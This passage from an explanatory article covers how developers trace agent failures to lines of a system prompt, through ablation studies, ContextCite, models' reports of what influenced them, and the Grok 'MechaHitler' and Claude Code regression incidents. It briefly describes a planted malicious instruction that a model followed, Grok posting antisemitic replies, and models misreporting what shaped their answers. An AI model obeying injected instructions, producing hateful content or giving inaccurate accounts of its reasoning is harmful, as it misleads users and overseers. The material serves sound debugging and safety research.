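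Interactions seem to be larger in the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) divided one version of that prompt into 56 blocks and found 22 that he could remove without breaking the tools or the security rules. He wrote one test for each of the 22 and measured how well Claude Haiku 4.5 complied as he removed blocks individually and in pairs.

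When Mason removed the block that forbids time estimates from the system prompt, average compliance over 22 tests fell by 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test of that instruction alone could lower the average by at most 1/22, or 0.045, so the block must have affected compliance with other instructions as well. In a Spanish translation of the prompt, removing the same block raised the average by 0.078.

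Mason thinks this happens because commands carry a different social force in different languages, which is possible but goes well beyond his data. He ran each test only three times, and in some tests the model judged its own output. The paper gives the number of these self-judged tests as 7 in one place and 18 in another. The study provides better evidence that blocks interact than it does for why they interact.

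A reader can find some interactions without running anything. *Arbiter* (2026), an earlier analysis of the same prompt, found 21 places where instructions interfered with each other, including four direct contradictions. For example, one instruction was to use the to-do list tool "VERY frequently", and another was never to use it while committing code.

After finding a contradiction in a prompt, a developer has to test the particular model to learn which of the two instructions it follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, that fell to 23 to 63 percent. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 instead tends to follow whichever instruction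 is nearer the end of the prompt.

### ContextCite: estimating the effect of every sentence

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, automated ablation for the documents in a prompt. Given a response, their method estimates how much each sentence contributed to it:

1. It splits the documents into sentences.
2. It makes several copies of the prompt and keeps each sentence in each copy with a probability of one half.
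3. For every copy, it calculates the probability f that the model would have given the original response.
4. It finds the weights that best predict f from the sentences each copy contains.

The last step fits the formula

log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps sentence i and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A weight of 3 means that keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by e³, or about 20.

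In one example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences with only 32 copies. Ordinary regression can't find 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. A developer who counts failures has to run each version many times. ContextCite avoids this by using the probability the model assigns to the response, which is possible only if the provider makes that probability available.

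To check ContextCite's scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the response fell. They also tested how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random groups of sentences. ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing each sentence in turn, on two question-answering tasks and one summarization task with two small open models. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in a document and the model followed it, ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score more than 95 percent of the time.

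That figure comes from a favorable case, because a planted command is a single strong cause. Tracing an agent's errors is harder in two ways. ContextCite explains one response, while a developer usually wants to explain a kind of behavior, such as skipping the tests, that can appear in many responses. An omission also leaves no sentence in the output to trace, so the developer would have to analyze the whole response or the point where the missing report should have begun.

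The formula also adds up separate effects and has no term for interactions, although random removal still handles interactions better than removing one line at a time. In the case where either of two lines makes the agent skip the tests, the average failure rate over random copies is 70 percent when the first line is present and 40 percent when it is absent. A linear fit gives each line an effect of 30 percentage points, where single removal gave zero. But the fit predicts a failure rate of 25 percent with neither line, when the true rate is 10 percent.

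Later methods address the cost or the interactions:

- *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the removal of each source more cheaply. One of its shortcuts uses a smaller model as a stand-in, which makes the scores less faithful to the original model.
- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns once how a model's internal attention relates to the effects of removal, then reuses that for new prompts instead of fitting new weights each time.
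- *SPEX* (2025) estimates interactions among more than 1,000 parts of an input. It assumes that only a few interactions matter, and can fail when many do.
- *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It reconstructed models' outputs 20 percent more faithfully than methods that score each part separately.
- *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a second model to imitate the first from its observed responses, for commercial models whose internal workings a developer can't see.

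The gain from counting interactions suggests that interactions are common enough to distort line-by-line scores. However, none of these figures comes from tracing an agent's mistake to a line of its system prompt.

### Asking the model what influenced it

Current models are poor at identifying what influenced their behavior, though asking the agent which line made it skip the tests would be much less work. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models trivia questions together with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any information they had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four times without the suggestion, and counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats, and as not influential if the model gave it at least three times anyway.

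The score averages a model's accuracy on the two kinds of case, so guessing gives 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named the suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 named it in 55 percent of those cases, but also in 23 percent of the cases where it had made no difference.

Fine-tuning on examples labeled by this removal test raised the score of the small open model Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86. The improvement carried over only partly to kinds of information outside the training set. Notes in the system prompt, the closest of these to an instruction, remained difficult.

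Models also misjudge what a proposed edit would do. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem. It changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models had predicted no change. In another case, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.7 to add three variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_" to a program. The model predicted no change, but all five of its programs then used an explicit loop, compared with two of five before. The researchers chose these failures as illustrations, but they also found only limited skill overall across 18 models. A developer can use a model's explanation to decide which line to test first, but still has to run the test.

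### Grok's posts in July 2025

Companies have used ablation on real failures. On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation xAI published that Friday. According to xAI, an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly added old instructions to Grok's input. The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

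xAI wrote that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the language responsible, and it named three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect that tone in its answer, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to match earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, so the search took less than four days, though the statement doesn't say how much less.

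A careful reader could have foreseen part of this, because a bot that reflects the tone of any post will reflect the tone of hateful ones. In that sense, Grok followed its instructions. But those instructions were in the prompt by accident, so anyone who read only the prompt xAI intended to use would not have seen them.

A reader might also have suspected the wrong instructions. A copy of what appears to be the whole statement, on the third-party site *groks instructies*, lists eleven added instructions. The three that xAI blamed do not include the one telling Grok that it was "maximally based" (internet slang for holding opinions without caring who objects) or the one telling it that it was extremely skeptical of mainstream authority.

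The copy also describes the tests xAI normally runs before a release, including trying the system prompt on simulated X users. It doesn't say whether this update went through them.

Outsiders can't check xAI's diagnosis. The company gave no failure rates or numbers of runs, and it deleted all eleven instructions, which would have fixed the problem whichever of them was responsible. PolitiFact notes that xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI didn't say in its statement whether it tested that line. Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting from users, which matching a thread's tone does not explain well.

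### Claude Code in April 2026

Anthropic published a more detailed account after users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
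| System prompt lines limiting the length of its text | 16 April | 20 April |

Only the last change was an instruction. The new lines told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested them internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality in its evaluations. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one by one. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the lines four days after releasing them.

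Effects of this size are hard to detect. If the 3 percent means three percentage points, and an agent completes about 70 percent of its tasks, a developer would need about 1,800 independent tasks for each version of the prompt to distinguish the drop from chance. Running the same tasks with both versions can reduce that number, but twenty runs would be too few. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks its evaluation contained.

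Anthropic also says that the lines hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". This may be the kind of interaction that removing one instruction at a time can mismeasure, but the post gives no figures for the combination.

Reading the prompt would not have revealed the other two causes. The deletion bug made the agent forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm it, even with full access to its own code. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

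The two accounts show that a few lines of instructions can damage a commercial product, and that companies can sometimes find those lines by ablation within days. They don't show how often tracing succeeds, because a company that looks for a faulty line and never finds one has less to publish, and small failures rarely lead to a public report. Companies also have a reason to blame the instructions, since a bad line sounds easier to fix than a bad model. xAI, for example, stressed that the cause was independent of its underlying language model.

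Both companies tested removing the instruction, but neither reports testing a reworded version. Asking for short messages may harm coding regardless of phrasing. In that case, the error came from the instruction's meaning, and a developer could in principle have found it by reading the instruction literally. It is also possible that only this phrasing caused harm.

### Corrections with side effects

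Anthropic added the length limits to Claude Code because Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, which Anthropic says made it better at hard problems but also used more output tokens. The added lines addressed the length but made the model worse at coding. OpenAI says one clarifying sentence almost always corrects a model, but this claim doesn't cover the sentence's effects on behavior the developer didn't mean to change. Dong and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale, when compatible additions to a prompt led GPT-5 to break conditions it had previously met.

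xAI had to correct one of its own corrections. A week after the "MechaHitler" posts, a newer model, Grok 4, was answering questions about its surname by searching the internet, where it found jokes about the incident. As Willison recorded, xAI mitigated this by editing the prompt. The new text told the model not to rely on outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in these cases. According to Willison, xAI later appended the words "even when asked", presumably because the first version had left that case open. A careful reader could have spotted such a gap, and here the developer did fix it by editing the text.

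Checking a correction takes more runs than people tend to expect. If an agent completes 20 runs without an error after an edit, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, since an agent with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of 20 clean runs (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developer needs about 300 clean runs to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. The developer also needs to check other behavior, including behavior that the edit doesn't mention.

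People often miss such side effects when they read outputs. In the user study for their Spotlight tool, Hedderich and colleagues showed 50 participants two groups of ten short texts and asked how the groups differed. In one task, the prompts named different doctors, which changed the doctor's gender in the texts, and fewer than 60 percent of participants noticed. In the other, the prompts placed a farm in Kansas or Kenya, which changed the crops. Only 25 percent found this difference, and 54 percent reported other differences, although the crops were the only systematic one.

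Spotlight's word patterns helped most on the farm task, but the researchers already knew that the pattern participants saw was the right one. A developer using Spotlight on a real edit gets a list of patterns and has to decide which ones matter.

An edit that seems trivial can make a large difference. Hedderich and colleagues gave a model 500 opinion questions and changed the separator in the prompt from a line break to a double bar. The share of answers that disagreed with the stated opinion rose from about half to 92 percent. Adding the surname "Smith" to a request for a story about a doctor changed the doctors from 73 percent female to 99 percent male. Someone who added the surname to personalize the story might never have thought to check how often the doctor was male or female.

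### Prompts that outlive their models

A correction is also specific to one model. When Hedderich and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and kept the same prompt for stories about a "Dr. Li", the share of female doctors rose from 56 to 79 percent. When they moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini, more than 60 percent of the stories about a doctor now mentioned oatmeal for breakfast. The prompts had not changed, so a developer who compared old and new prompt text would have found no cause.

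Instructions that help one model can be useless or harmful to another. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) tested a skill derived from Qwen models on two models from other families. Compared with a prompt without the skill, it scored 0.9 points lower on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.1 points higher on Gemma-3-4B. In *Prompt2Skill* (2026), a ready-made skill cut a very small Llama model's score on a reading test from 0.207 to 0.048. Mason found that Haiku followed one of Claude Code's rules about committing code perfectly in English and never in Mandarin, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 did the reverse.

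A heavily corrected prompt is especially vulnerable to a change of model. Each correction counteracts a habit of the model the developer tested, and it stays in the prompt even when a new version lacks that habit. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has instructed developers to apply model-specific lines only to the model that needs them.

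OpenAI's guide to prompt engineering similarly advises developers to build tests that measure how a prompt performs, and to pin a product to one *snapshot*, a dated version of a model that OpenAI keeps unchanged. Pinning gives a developer time to rerun the tests before adopting a new version. It protects only against changes to the model itself, so it would not have prevented the failures of Grok or Claude Code, where each company had changed what surrounded the model, including the text it received.
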